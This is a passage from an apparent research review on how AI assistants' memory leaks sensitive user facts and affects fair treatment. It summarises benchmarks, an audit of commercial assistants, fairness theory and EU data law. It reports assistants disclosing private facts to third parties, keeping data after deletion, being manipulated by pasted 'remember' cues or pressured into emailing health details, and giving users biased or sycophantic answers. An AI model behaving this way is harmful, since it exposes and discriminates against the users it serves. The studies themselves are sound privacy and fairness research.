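| Assistant can't consult its notes | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Assistant uses its notes | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Filter for stated facts | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
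| Filter for every cue | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Rewriting users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Rewriting the notes | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Instruction about replies | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

After stated facts were blocked, a model could still correctly infer 53% of the attributes, and the blocking removed about half of the improvement in continuity from memory. Blocking every cue lowered the share to 47%, but the answers were then no better than without memory. Both filters were also stricter than anything a company could build. They rejected whole messages, and the cue filter knew each user's true attributes, which a real filter would have to guess.

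The trial with real people had similar results. The eight participants were told not to state any of eight ordinary attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 30 conversations, the model had correctly inferred three to six of these attributes for each person. For seven of the participants, these included at least one attribute that they didn't remember stating.

These losses are probably larger than a real category list would cause. The 24 attributes included household size, type of housing and number of vehicles, and a filter for only health and religion would remove much less. But the details that reveal a listed fact are often the ones that make memory useful. To hide Adam's coeliac disease completely, the assistant would have to forget his gluten-free recipes, and to hide his sexual orientation, it would have to forget whose birthday he is planning.

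Rewording messages before they reach the assistant can also make its answers less useful. In a small test, two members of Dash's team checked the answers to questions reworded by their tool and judged that 87% to 91% were still as useful, depending on the version of the tool. The researchers did not check whether a model could still infer the attribute from the new wording. For example, "What can people with coeliac disease eat at Christmas?" no longer mentions Adam, but few people would ask it unless they or someone in their family had the disease.

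The instruction about replies did best because it interrupts a loop in which an assistant with memory tends to bring up what it has noted, users confirm or add to it, and the notes become more revealing. The assistant could still use what people had asked for, tried or preferred, so it could suggest gluten-free bread without mentioning an illness. The instruction kept most of the benefit of memory and reduced correct inferences to the level of an assistant that couldn't consult its notes. But when one stronger model made inferences from one of the two sets of notes, the reduction was too small to be statistically significant.

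The instruction also leaves the existing notes in place, and someone else who reads a reply may still work out the attribute. The attribute can influence an answer without being mentioned, so an assistant could follow the instruction perfectly and still show Adam only the cheapest flats.

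## Which kinds of information leak, openly and through clues

When an AI assistant writes to a user's landlord or books a hotel, someone else reads what it sends. The message may state a sensitive attribute, which is *direct disclosure*, or only give clues that let the reader infer it, which is *inferential leakage*. Most tests of assistants have looked for direct disclosure, which is easier to count.

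### The right facts for the right message

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that remembers many facts about a user shares only those a message needs. The test is based on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and uses ten invented people, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as money, health, housing and relationships. The model receives all the facts about one person and writes a message on that person's behalf, for example to apply for a loan or to explain symptoms to an emergency room.

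The researchers first had GPT-5 decide which facts belonged in which message. With about 46 tasks per person, that meant nearly 7,000 decisions for each person. GPT-5 answered ten times in each of three roles: a person who distrusts organisations with data, one who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one who hardly worries about privacy. A decision counted only if all three roles agreed completely. For a typical message, this left about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones, and the researchers ignored the rest as ambiguous. This strict rule limits the test to fairly clear violations, but one model agreeing with itself in three roles is weaker evidence than agreement among three people. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test.

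Each model wrote every message five times, and another model checked which facts the messages stated in full. The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that appeared at least once where they did not belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message contained.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
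| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o revealed the least, but it also left out more than half of what its messages needed.

The violation rates are much higher than the risk in a single message, because a fact counts as a violation even if it appears only once. A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in a message has a 23% chance of appearing in at least one of five versions, but a real user would normally send only one. With one version of each message, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, or about 14 facts per person, spread over many recipients. With five versions, the rate reached 25.1%.

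Many of the leaked facts were in the same category as the facts the recipient needed. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14% of those it didn't need. A list of sensitive categories can't prevent this, since both groups of facts are financial. If Adam asks his landlord for more time, the letter has to mention the two missed payments but not his credit card debt. Other messages revealed facts from a different category. One told a landlord about the writer's suspended nursing licence, and another gave a human resources department the case number of a divorce.

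Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations, but they also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before it wrote reduced violations with almost no loss of needed information. When the researchers added more inappropriate facts to memory and kept the necessary ones constant, violations rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

The models in the table are all from 2025 or earlier, and two later papers suggest that training can greatly improve or worsen the results. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that reduced a small Qwen model's violation rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones.

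Workplace agents have similar problems. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues) found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% when agents had to pass on essential information from company records while withholding sensitive details. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that agents with memory committed more violations than agents without it, and that the rate rose as they accumulated material, regardless of its order.

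*PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several users and found that they mishandled plain personal attributes in only 1.6% of cases, compared with 35.9% for private details attached to other information and 53.0% for distractors. An agent may therefore recognise an obviously personal fact and still pass on a private detail that comes with a work document.

### What five commercial assistants kept and repeated

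Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited finished products, so their test included the step where a company's system selects what to save. Tests that put invented facts straight into a model's context skip that step. The researchers used free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 attributes in 11 categories, based partly on California's privacy law, and chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess. Through each account, they mentioned the attributes while asking for help with ordinary tasks, without asking the assistant to remember anything.

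The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the memory. To look for the attributes, they read the memory page where there was one, asked the assistant a general question about what it remembered, and asked about each attribute by name.

| Assistant | Visible on the memory page | Recovered by asking about each attribute | Found by any of these methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% |
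| Replika | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% |

A user who checked only the memory page would have missed about half of what ChatGPT could recall and everything Gemini and Copilot could recall. Part of the gap could come from deleted chats that the companies were slow to remove.

ChatGPT kept every financial attribute and life event, along with 91% of the health attributes. It also kept all the "sensitive events", a category that includes divorce, addiction treatment and domestic violence. Claude kept the fewest attributes overall and no identifiers, but it kept all the financial ones.

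In a second version of the test, the details came in pasted text containing words such as "remember", which an assistant could mistake for the user's own instruction. The average share of details stored rose from 49% to 58%. Claude went from storing no identifiers to storing half of them, and Gemini went from storing no sensitive events to storing all of them.

| Category | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Claude | Replika |
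|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 53% | 55% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Health | 80% | 70% | 77% | 3% | 35% |
| Financial | 98% | 94% | 69% | 4% | 40% |
| Life events | 78% | 67% | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Sensitive events | 75% | 100% | 100% | 17% | 20% |

On average, the assistants acknowledged saving 30% of identifiers, 53% of health details and 62% of sensitive events. They refused to reveal identifiers most often, at 31.3% of the time, and refused to reveal preferences only 4.8% of the time. ChatGPT and Copilot also stored sexual preferences when the pasted text contained memory words.

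This contrast may reflect how easily software can detect each kind of information rather than how important the companies consider it. Even simple software can detect passport and card numbers because they have fixed formats, but people can describe a miscarriage or their family's reaction to their coming out in many different ways. Claude's figures may also have changed since the audit, because Anthropic later introduced a default rule against remembering sensitive topics.

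Jarin, Le and Markopoulou count a correct answer as leakage even when the account holder asks the question. By that measure, an assistant that correctly answers Adam's question about his coeliac disease has leaked it. Recall is more clearly a problem when someone else uses the account or the user has deleted the information.

For the deletion test, the researchers deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and then asked about each attribute. ChatGPT still answered correctly 27% of the time, Copilot 24%, Replika 13%, Claude under 1% and Gemini never, though Claude and Gemini both revealed more in the version with pasted text. Across the assistants, correct answers were most common for life events, at 20%. Some correct answers may have been guesses, though ChatGPT also recalled ulcerative colitis, which is harder to guess than whether somebody drinks alcohol. Asking the same questions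 on accounts that had never received the details would show how much guessing contributed.

The researchers also tried indirect and pressuring requests, which sometimes revealed attributes that a plain question had not, especially about health and harmful habits. Testing an assistant therefore requires more than one style of question.

The email test came closest to a real disclosure. The researchers tried to make Gemini email remembered facts to another person. They counted an attribute as disclosed only if it appeared in the email that arrived but not in the current conversation. Gemini disclosed the attribute in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. The disclosed facts included a miscarriage, heavy drinking and a family's rejection of someone who had come out as gay. Because the requests were designed to draw out such facts, the 31.9% rate does not apply to ordinary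 emails. The researchers tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not send emails on their own.

Gemini protected identifiers better, at 10%, but that figure depends on what the researchers counted as an identifier. They classed a home address as location and a mother's maiden name as family information. Gemini's emails included both of these details, either of which a thief could use.

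### What a reader can work out

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage that a search for a sensitive attribute's name would miss. Its 950 cases combine ten invented people, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine requests, leaving out implausible combinations such as a pregnant man. The attributes are illnesses, pregnancy, two religions, financial distress and low income. The requests concern travel, meals and meetings, and none is an attempt to extract private information.

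In each case, the assistant has 27 ordinary memories about the person and three records that point to one attribute, such as a note from a diabetes clinic. It receives a message from a colleague or organiser and writes a reply. Another model then plays the recipient. It sees the reply but not the memories, and can make up to three guesses about the person's private attributes.

A recipient might guess correctly by luck, or because of something in the ordinary memories. Huang and colleagues therefore repeat every case without the three sensitive records and subtract the result:

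leakage = average of (G with the sensitive records − G without them)

G is 1 if the recipient guesses the attribute from any of five replies, and 0 otherwise. If the recipient guesses an attribute in 30 of 100 cases with the records and in 5 of 100 without them, the leakage is 25%, because the records account for only 25 of the 30 correct guesses.

The researchers also separated leakage from information the recipient needed. Three models read each memory, identified any firm requirement it stated and judged whether the task depended on it. The models agreed on 94.5% of these judgements, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. They counted a case towards leakage only if the reply could serve its purpose without mentioning any requirement from the sensitive records.

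Each assistant wrote its replies under two sets of instructions. One told it to personalise the reply, and the other added a warning not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Named, without the warning | Inferable, without the warning | Named, with the warning | Inferable, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
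| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the warning, the first three models named the attribute in under 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25%. The replies met the requirements of the task almost as often with the warning as without it. Without the warning, more reasoning reduced how often GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the recipient could still infer it about 40% of the time.

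The clues were often well-meant requests that the assistant made without being asked. A request for low-salt food suggested high blood pressure, and one for pasteurised food and extra legroom suggested pregnancy. Asking whether the company would pay for the hotel suggested money trouble.

In Huang and colleagues' worked example, Paula has type 1 diabetes, and her company wants to send her to a conference in Chicago. A coordinator asks whether the dates suit her and whether the hotel should know about any special needs. Without the warning, GPT-6.1 Sol mentions a meeting that clashes with checkout time, asks for vegetarian breakfasts, and requests "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". The recipient's first guess is diabetes. When the assistant doesn't have the diabetes records, the recipient guesses only that Paula is vegetarian.

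Paula may well need the refrigerator. Huang and colleagues suggest asking for one without mentioning medicine. People also want refrigerators for leftovers or baby food, so the request wouldn't by itself suggest an illness. They also suggest that when a reply might reveal something sensitive, the assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it. If Paula wants to be sure the refrigerator is cold enough, the assistant could ask the hotel directly. The hotel might then guess her illness, but her employer wouldn't have to know.

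The example also shows a weakness in how the test separates naming from inference. "Insulin" is not on its list of words that name diabetes, so the reply counts as a clue rather than a direct disclosure. "Halal meal" is likewise counted as a clue to Islam. Most readers would say that such a reply more or less states the attribute. A broader list of words would narrow the gap between the two columns, but it wouldn't change how often the recipient learned the attribute.

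Removing the attribute's name from memory made almost no difference. With the warning, the recipient's first guess identified the attribute in 21.0% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases when the model had the original records, and in 20.6% when the researchers had removed words such as "type 1 diabetes" but kept the details about insulin and glucose monitors. When the records were replaced with a statement that the person had the illness, the rate was 14.0%, perhaps because the assistant had fewer details to use. A memory filter that blocks only direct assertions, like the one in the GPT-5 instructions, could therefore keep out the diagnosis and let in the more revealing list of supplies.

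The simulated recipient could be better or worse at guessing than a real one. It was instructed to look for private attributes, while a busy coordinator might just book the room. But a coordinator who has had lunch with Paula knows things about her that weren't available to the model. The figures also come from a recipient with five replies to work from, while a colleague would normally get one.

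Adam's coeliac disease would often fall outside this test, because a restaurant has to know about it. If his assistant asks for food "without gluten, prepared separately", the restaurant may guess the reason, and discreet wording can't fully prevent that. The assistant can still choose who receives the request. It could send it to the restaurant and tell the colleague organising the dinner only that Adam is coming.

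### Do badly drawn categories cause the leaks?

In the audit of commercial assistants, health details leaked more than passport numbers, but that doesn't prove that a different category list would have protected the health details. The difference could come from the list, the fixed format of passport numbers, or how the companies trained their models. To find out, researchers would have to change the categories and keep everything else the same.

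Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, using a test with a different kind of leakage. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had measured how often an unrelated memory distorts an answer, for example when Adam asks for a running plan and the assistant brings up his rent. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and the worst leaks were of memories about education into answers about health. People checked every case for realism, but the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so everyday rates are probably lower.

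Hannoon and colleagues gave seven models the same memories in different arrangements. One was a plain list, and another sorted the memories under 11 headings, such as health, finance, housing and romantic relationships. A third let a model add at most two headings of its own, such as family. The table also includes two simpler defences.

| What the model received | An unrelated memory affected the answer | The model failed to use a helpful memory properly |
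|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56% | 23% |
| 11 fixed categories | About 51% | 24% |
| Fixed categories plus new ones | About 47% | 21% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24% | 71% |
| Plain list, with an instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28% | 32% |

Fixed categories reduced leakage, and a more flexible set reduced it more, but the instruction reduced it about three times as much as the best set of categories. The instruction also made the models less likely to use memories that would have helped. Splitting each fixed category into subcategories reduced leakage by only 4.2 points, less than leaving the categories whole.

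The flexible set's advantage doesn't come only from its new headings, since the researchers also rewrote the descriptions of the original 11. The fixed set still shows how boundaries between headings can cause mistakes, because every memory had to go under exactly one heading even if it belonged under several. Adam's coeliac disease would go under health, so a model that looked only at his hobbies and preferences when he asked for a recipe could miss it.

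Some information falls into a sensitive category only when an assistant combines separate details. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases of this kind in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one, a user's first conversation explains that a programme with an unremarkable name is a repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. Later conversations connect the user to that programme and give the date of the next payment. Only the combined conversations reveal that this user is repaying rent arrears at a particular centre on a particular day. The user then asks for a message to a letting office about changing a payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the programme.

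The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers connected the person with the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model could read all the old conversations. A filter that checks one fact at a time could approve each of these facts, whatever categories it used. A more capable model might behave differently, since this one completed the task to the test's standard in at most about a fifth of cases.

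None of these tests compares the lists of sensitive information that people argue about. Researchers could give the same assistant a memory filter based on Article 9, then one based on the 15 categories that users wanted forgotten, and measure what leaks and how useful the answers are with each. They would also need real users, because only real users can report whether they would mind, for example, a colleague guessing that they have diabetes.

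The tests also have gaps. Huang and colleagues deliberately excluded identifiers, since a passport number doesn't affect what somebody eats or where they stay. Their ten attributes also don't include sexual orientation, union membership or low self-esteem. The audit of commercial assistants includes union membership, but groups it with travel, shopping and pets. If an assistant protected information about Adam's union meetings badly and his shopping well, the average for that category wouldn't show the difference.

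## How the choice of categories affects fair treatment

Lawmakers listed certain facts as sensitive largely to prevent discrimination, and keeping those facts out of an assistant's memory only partly serves that aim. Remembering a user's religion, health or ethnicity can change the answers the user gets, and a memory filter can prevent some of this. But other facts may stand in for the missing trait, the user may lose help that depended on it, and the company may no longer be able to tell whether the assistant treats one group worse than another.

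### The same question from different users

Most experiments on unequal treatment give a model the same question several times, change only the information it has about the user, and compare the answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI did this with real ChatGPT conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). ChatGPT can keep a user's first name in memory, and they had six models answer the opening messages again as if that name were different. They then used another model to check the pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. For example, one request for project ideas mentioned "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to women and engineering projects to men would count as a stereotype.

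Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs for random English requests. They were more common in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the oldest model's rate was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Human raters mostly agreed with the model's judgements about gender but less often about race, so the results for race are less certain.

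A first name is a weak hint, and an assistant's memory can contain much more. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models whole user profiles. They wrote two profiles for each of 30 invented people, one with money, connections and a supportive family, and one without. The models then took a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man called Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. The user's profile should have made no difference, since the questions were about other people. The researchers also removed nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary between groups.

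The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 59% | 66% |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, and one did significantly better for disadvantaged users. The gaps are modest, since one question out of 33 is worth three points. For several models, adding any profile lowered scores more than switching from an advantaged profile to a disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with an advantaged profile and only three more with a disadvantaged one. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern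 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Of 1,000 requests that had produced sycophantic answers, 57.8% showed a general tendency across 20 profiles, and only 5.5% showed a bias tied to a specific profile.

Fang and colleagues also tested 81 combinations of gender, age, religion and ethnicity. Several models were less accurate when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but one small Qwen model was more accurate for Muslim and non-binary users. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model, so a company can't assume that its product shares a bias found in another. Training a small model on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant profiles reduced its gap from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 points in favour of disadvantaged ones, but also made it somewhat worse at following instructions.

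How a model learns about a user's trait strongly affects whether it treats groups differently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, with 24 tests for each way. Names in the background instructions led to significant differences between groups in one test, real conversation histories in nine, and users' direct statements about themselves in 20. When users stated their age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and told them to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often. Some models were more than five points less accurate for users described as non-binary than for men when judging medical claims and moral disputes.

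These results partly support memory filters. If "I am non-binary" changes more answers than a name or an old chat does, leaving that statement out of memory should prevent some unequal treatment. But a filter would not remove the nine differences found with conversation histories, because the researchers chose histories in which nobody stated these traits. A saved note would also probably have less effect than a statement in the user's latest message, which a model may treat as a request to take the trait into account.

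A test for racial bias can mislead if it indicates users' race in only one way. In Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues' *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.2, answered 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law. Some requests came with a saved memory such as "User name is Tyrone", some with a stated race, some with an earlier conversation, and some were in African American English. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and stated race often did, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users while others favoured White users. A company that tested only names could wrongly conclude that its assistant treats Black and White users alike.

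### Why removing the trait is not enough

The simplest idea of a fair system is what computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines a system as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use any protected attribute in its decisions. A memory filter that removes religion meets this standard, at least for facts that come from memory.

Removing mentions of a group from an assistant's data may not prevent unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 200 in group A and 800 in group B, and a filter has removed every mention of the groups. The assistant still has data on where users shop. One kind of shop is used by 80% of group A and 10% of group B, and the assistant shows that shop's customers a different selection of flats than it shows other users.

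| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 800 |
| Customers of the shop | 160 | 80 |
| Share who see different flats | 80% | 10% |

Members of group A are eight times as likely as other users to see different flats, although the assistant has no record of who belongs to the group. They make up a fifth of the users but two thirds (160) of the 240 people affected. A random selection of 240 users would include about 48 of them.

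The rule also affects 80 people in group B, who get the treatment meant for somebody else, and misses 40 people in group A. Removing the shop from memory would help only until the assistant started using another proxy. If that proxy applied to half of group A and a tenth of group B, members of group A would still be five times as likely to see different flats.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) attributes this problem to redundant encoding, meaning that the same information is present in several places. Once someone has been active online for months, deleting the sex and sexual interest fields from their Facebook profile "almost surely does not hide homosexuality". An older example is redlining, in which lenders refused or limited services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour, and could do so without asking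 anybody's race.

They also considered letting people choose which attributes an online service should ignore, much like an assistant's memory settings, but pointed out the same weakness, that neither the user nor the company may know which other facts reveal the attribute. For example, Adam could tell his assistant to forget his religion without realizing that the butcher he uses could reveal it.

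Their own proposal is to treat people alike if they are alike for the task in question. They express this as a condition:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) stands for the probabilities of the different answers that user x might get, and D measures how much those probabilities differ between two users. The distance d measures how different the two users are for that task. If Adam and another user have the same budget and want the same kind of flat, d is zero, so they must have the same chance of seeing each flat, even if they buy their meat at different shops. If they both ask for a recipe and only Adam has coeliac disease, d is large, so their answers may differ.

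Deciding on d is difficult. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could set it publicly. That might work for credit cards, but nobody could do it for everything people ask an assistant. The condition is still useful for tests, because a tester can choose one task, make up two users who should get the same answers, and check whether they do.

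### Useful tailoring and stereotyping

People often want an assistant to give different users different answers. If Adam has told an assistant that he has coeliac disease and asks it for a cake recipe, it should leave out wheat flour. He disclosed the condition himself, the recipe depends on it, and the change helps him.

His religion is a harder case because he never stated it. An assistant can use the receipts from the halal butcher in reasonable and unreasonable ways. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts the claims that models make about users into four kinds, which the table applies to Adam.

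| What the assistant might claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| He buys meat from a halal butcher | Grounded in what it knows |
| He may want a halal option when he orders meat | Reasonable inference |
| He doesn't drink alcohol | Stereotype |
| He asked for prayer times in his calendar | Fabricated |

If Adam asks for a restaurant that serves halal lamb, the assistant can find one without concluding anything about his faith. A Christian whose husband eats halal food would need the same restaurant. If Adam asks which wine goes with the lamb and the assistant recommends only fruit juice, it is acting on an assumption about Muslims instead of answering his question. The assistant can test an answer by checking whether it would suit anyone with the same need, including people without the sensitive trait.

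A true, grounded fact can still lead to unfair treatment. Adam did miss two rent payments, so an assistant that hid better flats from him for that reason would be relying on accurate information. Sorting claims by their evidence can't show whether that is fair, because the answer depends on which facts should matter for which tasks.

Models often bring up a sensitive fact when the request gives them no reason to. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,400 ordinary requests with invented user histories, each containing one disclosure marked as sensitive. In one case, a user asked for a quiet Saturday to help them "feel like myself again". The user's history mentioned painting, cycling and a gender transition. A good answer would suggest sketching or a bike ride, while an intrusive one would recommend reconnecting with the LGBTQ community.

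The researchers scored how much each answer relied on the user's history uninvited, from 0 to 100. Without a history, all four models scored close to 0. With one, GPT-5.4-mini scored 11, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71, and the other two scored above 80. When the user explicitly invited the model to use earlier conversations, it used the sensitive fact more, and its answers were about as helpful as before. These scores reflect one deliberately cautious policy, and some users might have liked the intrusive suggestion. But an assistant that keeps returning to someone's transition treats that person differently from a user whose history contains only hobbies.

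Simply using memory less would not solve this. The *PersistBench* test by Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a remembered fact was necessary or clearly helpful. Performance on these cases was only weakly related to how well a model ignored irrelevant facts, so companies need to test both. GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant facts, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful ones.

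### Help that disappears with the trait

Disabled people have a lot to lose from a filter that removes health information. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used AI assistants or had cut back on them. Seven welcomed an assistant remembering facts about their disability or body because they didn't have to explain them again. One blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see."

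An assistant that forgets what users have told it can also give useless advice. One participant had told the assistant about their muscular dystrophy, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. It warned another participant, who can't stand, not to stand up too quickly. In both cases the assistant failed to use what it had been told, and a filter that removed those facts would make such answers more likely.

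The same people also said that assistants brought up remembered facts too often. After learning that a participant had caregivers, an assistant ended every answer about drinking water with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Someone planning a trip kept getting recommendations for the same wheelchair taxi company, even when it had nothing to do with the question. Taheri and colleagues found that participants judged a remembered fact by whether it was relevant and whether the assistant explained where it came from. The group was small and mostly experienced with technology, so the interviews can't show how common either problem is.

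Many participants described a need instead of naming a condition, for instance by asking for places that a wheelchair can reach. A note in the same form, like "prefers gluten-free recipes" for Adam, would lead to fewer assumptions about the rest of the person's life.

A filter also burdens some users more than others. If an assistant remembers ordinary preferences but excludes health and religion, someone who avoids meat because they dislike it has to say so only once, while Adam has to mention his coeliac disease every time he wants a recipe and an observant Muslim has to keep asking for halal food. The people who repeat themselves most are often the ones the list is meant to protect. An opt-in setting for sensitive topics reduces this burden, but only for users who find it. The experiments on unequal replies did not measure this burden because they compared answers to single questions,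 not the work people had to do over months.

### Testing for unfairness with data that the law restricts

Removing a trait can also hide unfair treatment from the company responsible for it. In the flats example, a company that doesn't know who belongs to which group sees only that 24% of its users got a different selection, not that the figure was 80% in one group and 10% in the other. As *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains, checking whether a system makes more mistakes for some groups often requires labels for those groups, at least during evaluation.

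Guessing the groups from a proxy gives unreliable results. Suppose a different rule affected everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If the company assumed that the shop's customers were group A and everybody else was group B, it would find that the rule affected 67% of the first group and 5% of the second. The gap would appear to be about 61 percentage points when it was really 100.

Even with correct labels, equal overall rates can hide unequal treatment within a group. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who reaches people with HIV at the same rate as everyone else but singles out those with AIDS. Similarly, a company that compared only Muslims with non-Muslims could miss worse treatment of poor Muslims.

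To compare its assistant's answers for Muslim and non-Muslim users, a company has to know which users are Muslim, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of that information. The company could ask volunteers for explicit consent, but people who have experienced discrimination may be less willing to volunteer. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act also let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, use special category data to find and correct bias if they met strict conditions.

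The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, in force since July 2026. Under the adopted text, the use of the data must be strictly necessary, and a company must meet all six of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, including by replacing names with codes.
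- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The main change is that *deployers* of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, can now use the rule too, as can providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. This matters for assistants because one that helps with recipes and letters is not usually a high-risk system. The newly included organisations can use the rule only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

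Supporters argue that bias can arise in any kind of AI system. The law's explanation gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. Deployers may also notice problems that the original developer can't see. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), Barczentewicz explains that the rule works through the GDPR's existing exception for substantial public interest, which gives bias tests a firm legal basis. However, ztfr.eu points out that a company also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds.

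Critics mostly accept the aim but worry about how widely the exception could apply. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities said in a January 2026 opinion that it should have a clearly limited scope and apply only where strictly necessary. Marina Kaljurand, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the "technological neutrality of the GDPR will no longer exist", because AI would get permission that other technologies lack. The adopted text keeps the requirement of strict necessity, which addresses part of the authorities' concern but not Kaljurand's objection.

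For assistants, the first condition may be the hardest to interpret. The experiments with names and profiles show that researchers can learn a lot from invented users, so a regulator might ask why a company needs to know real users' religions. The best answer, which comes from the work on different cues, is that invented profiles contain only the cues a researcher thought of and can miss those in real users' dialects, shopping habits and old conversations. A company could start with invented users and turn to real data for what the invented users can't show.

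The rule has two weaknesses as a protection for users. It does not require companies outside the high-risk category to look for bias, so an assistant's maker can lawfully avoid finding out. It also bars other parties from accessing the data, which protects people from leaks but makes it hard for independent researchers to check the company's results with the same data. The public is left relying on the company's account of its own fairness.

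A company could keep the data for such tests away from the assistant. Adam might tell a separate research team whether he is a Muslim, without the assistant having that information when it answers him. The company can then check for religious bias and still forbid the assistant to use religion, provided that the data for the check never enters the assistant's memory.

### People the lists leave out

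Article 9 doesn't list poverty, and most categories in company lists don't cover it well either. Fang and colleagues begin with the example of Sarah, a single mother with two jobs. Neither fact is special category data. Class usually shows in details like these, along with a person's school, accent or address, so even Firefox's broad filter for financial topics would catch only some of these details. ChatGPT has saved users' economic and living conditions as long-term notes, according to Zaman and Hoque.

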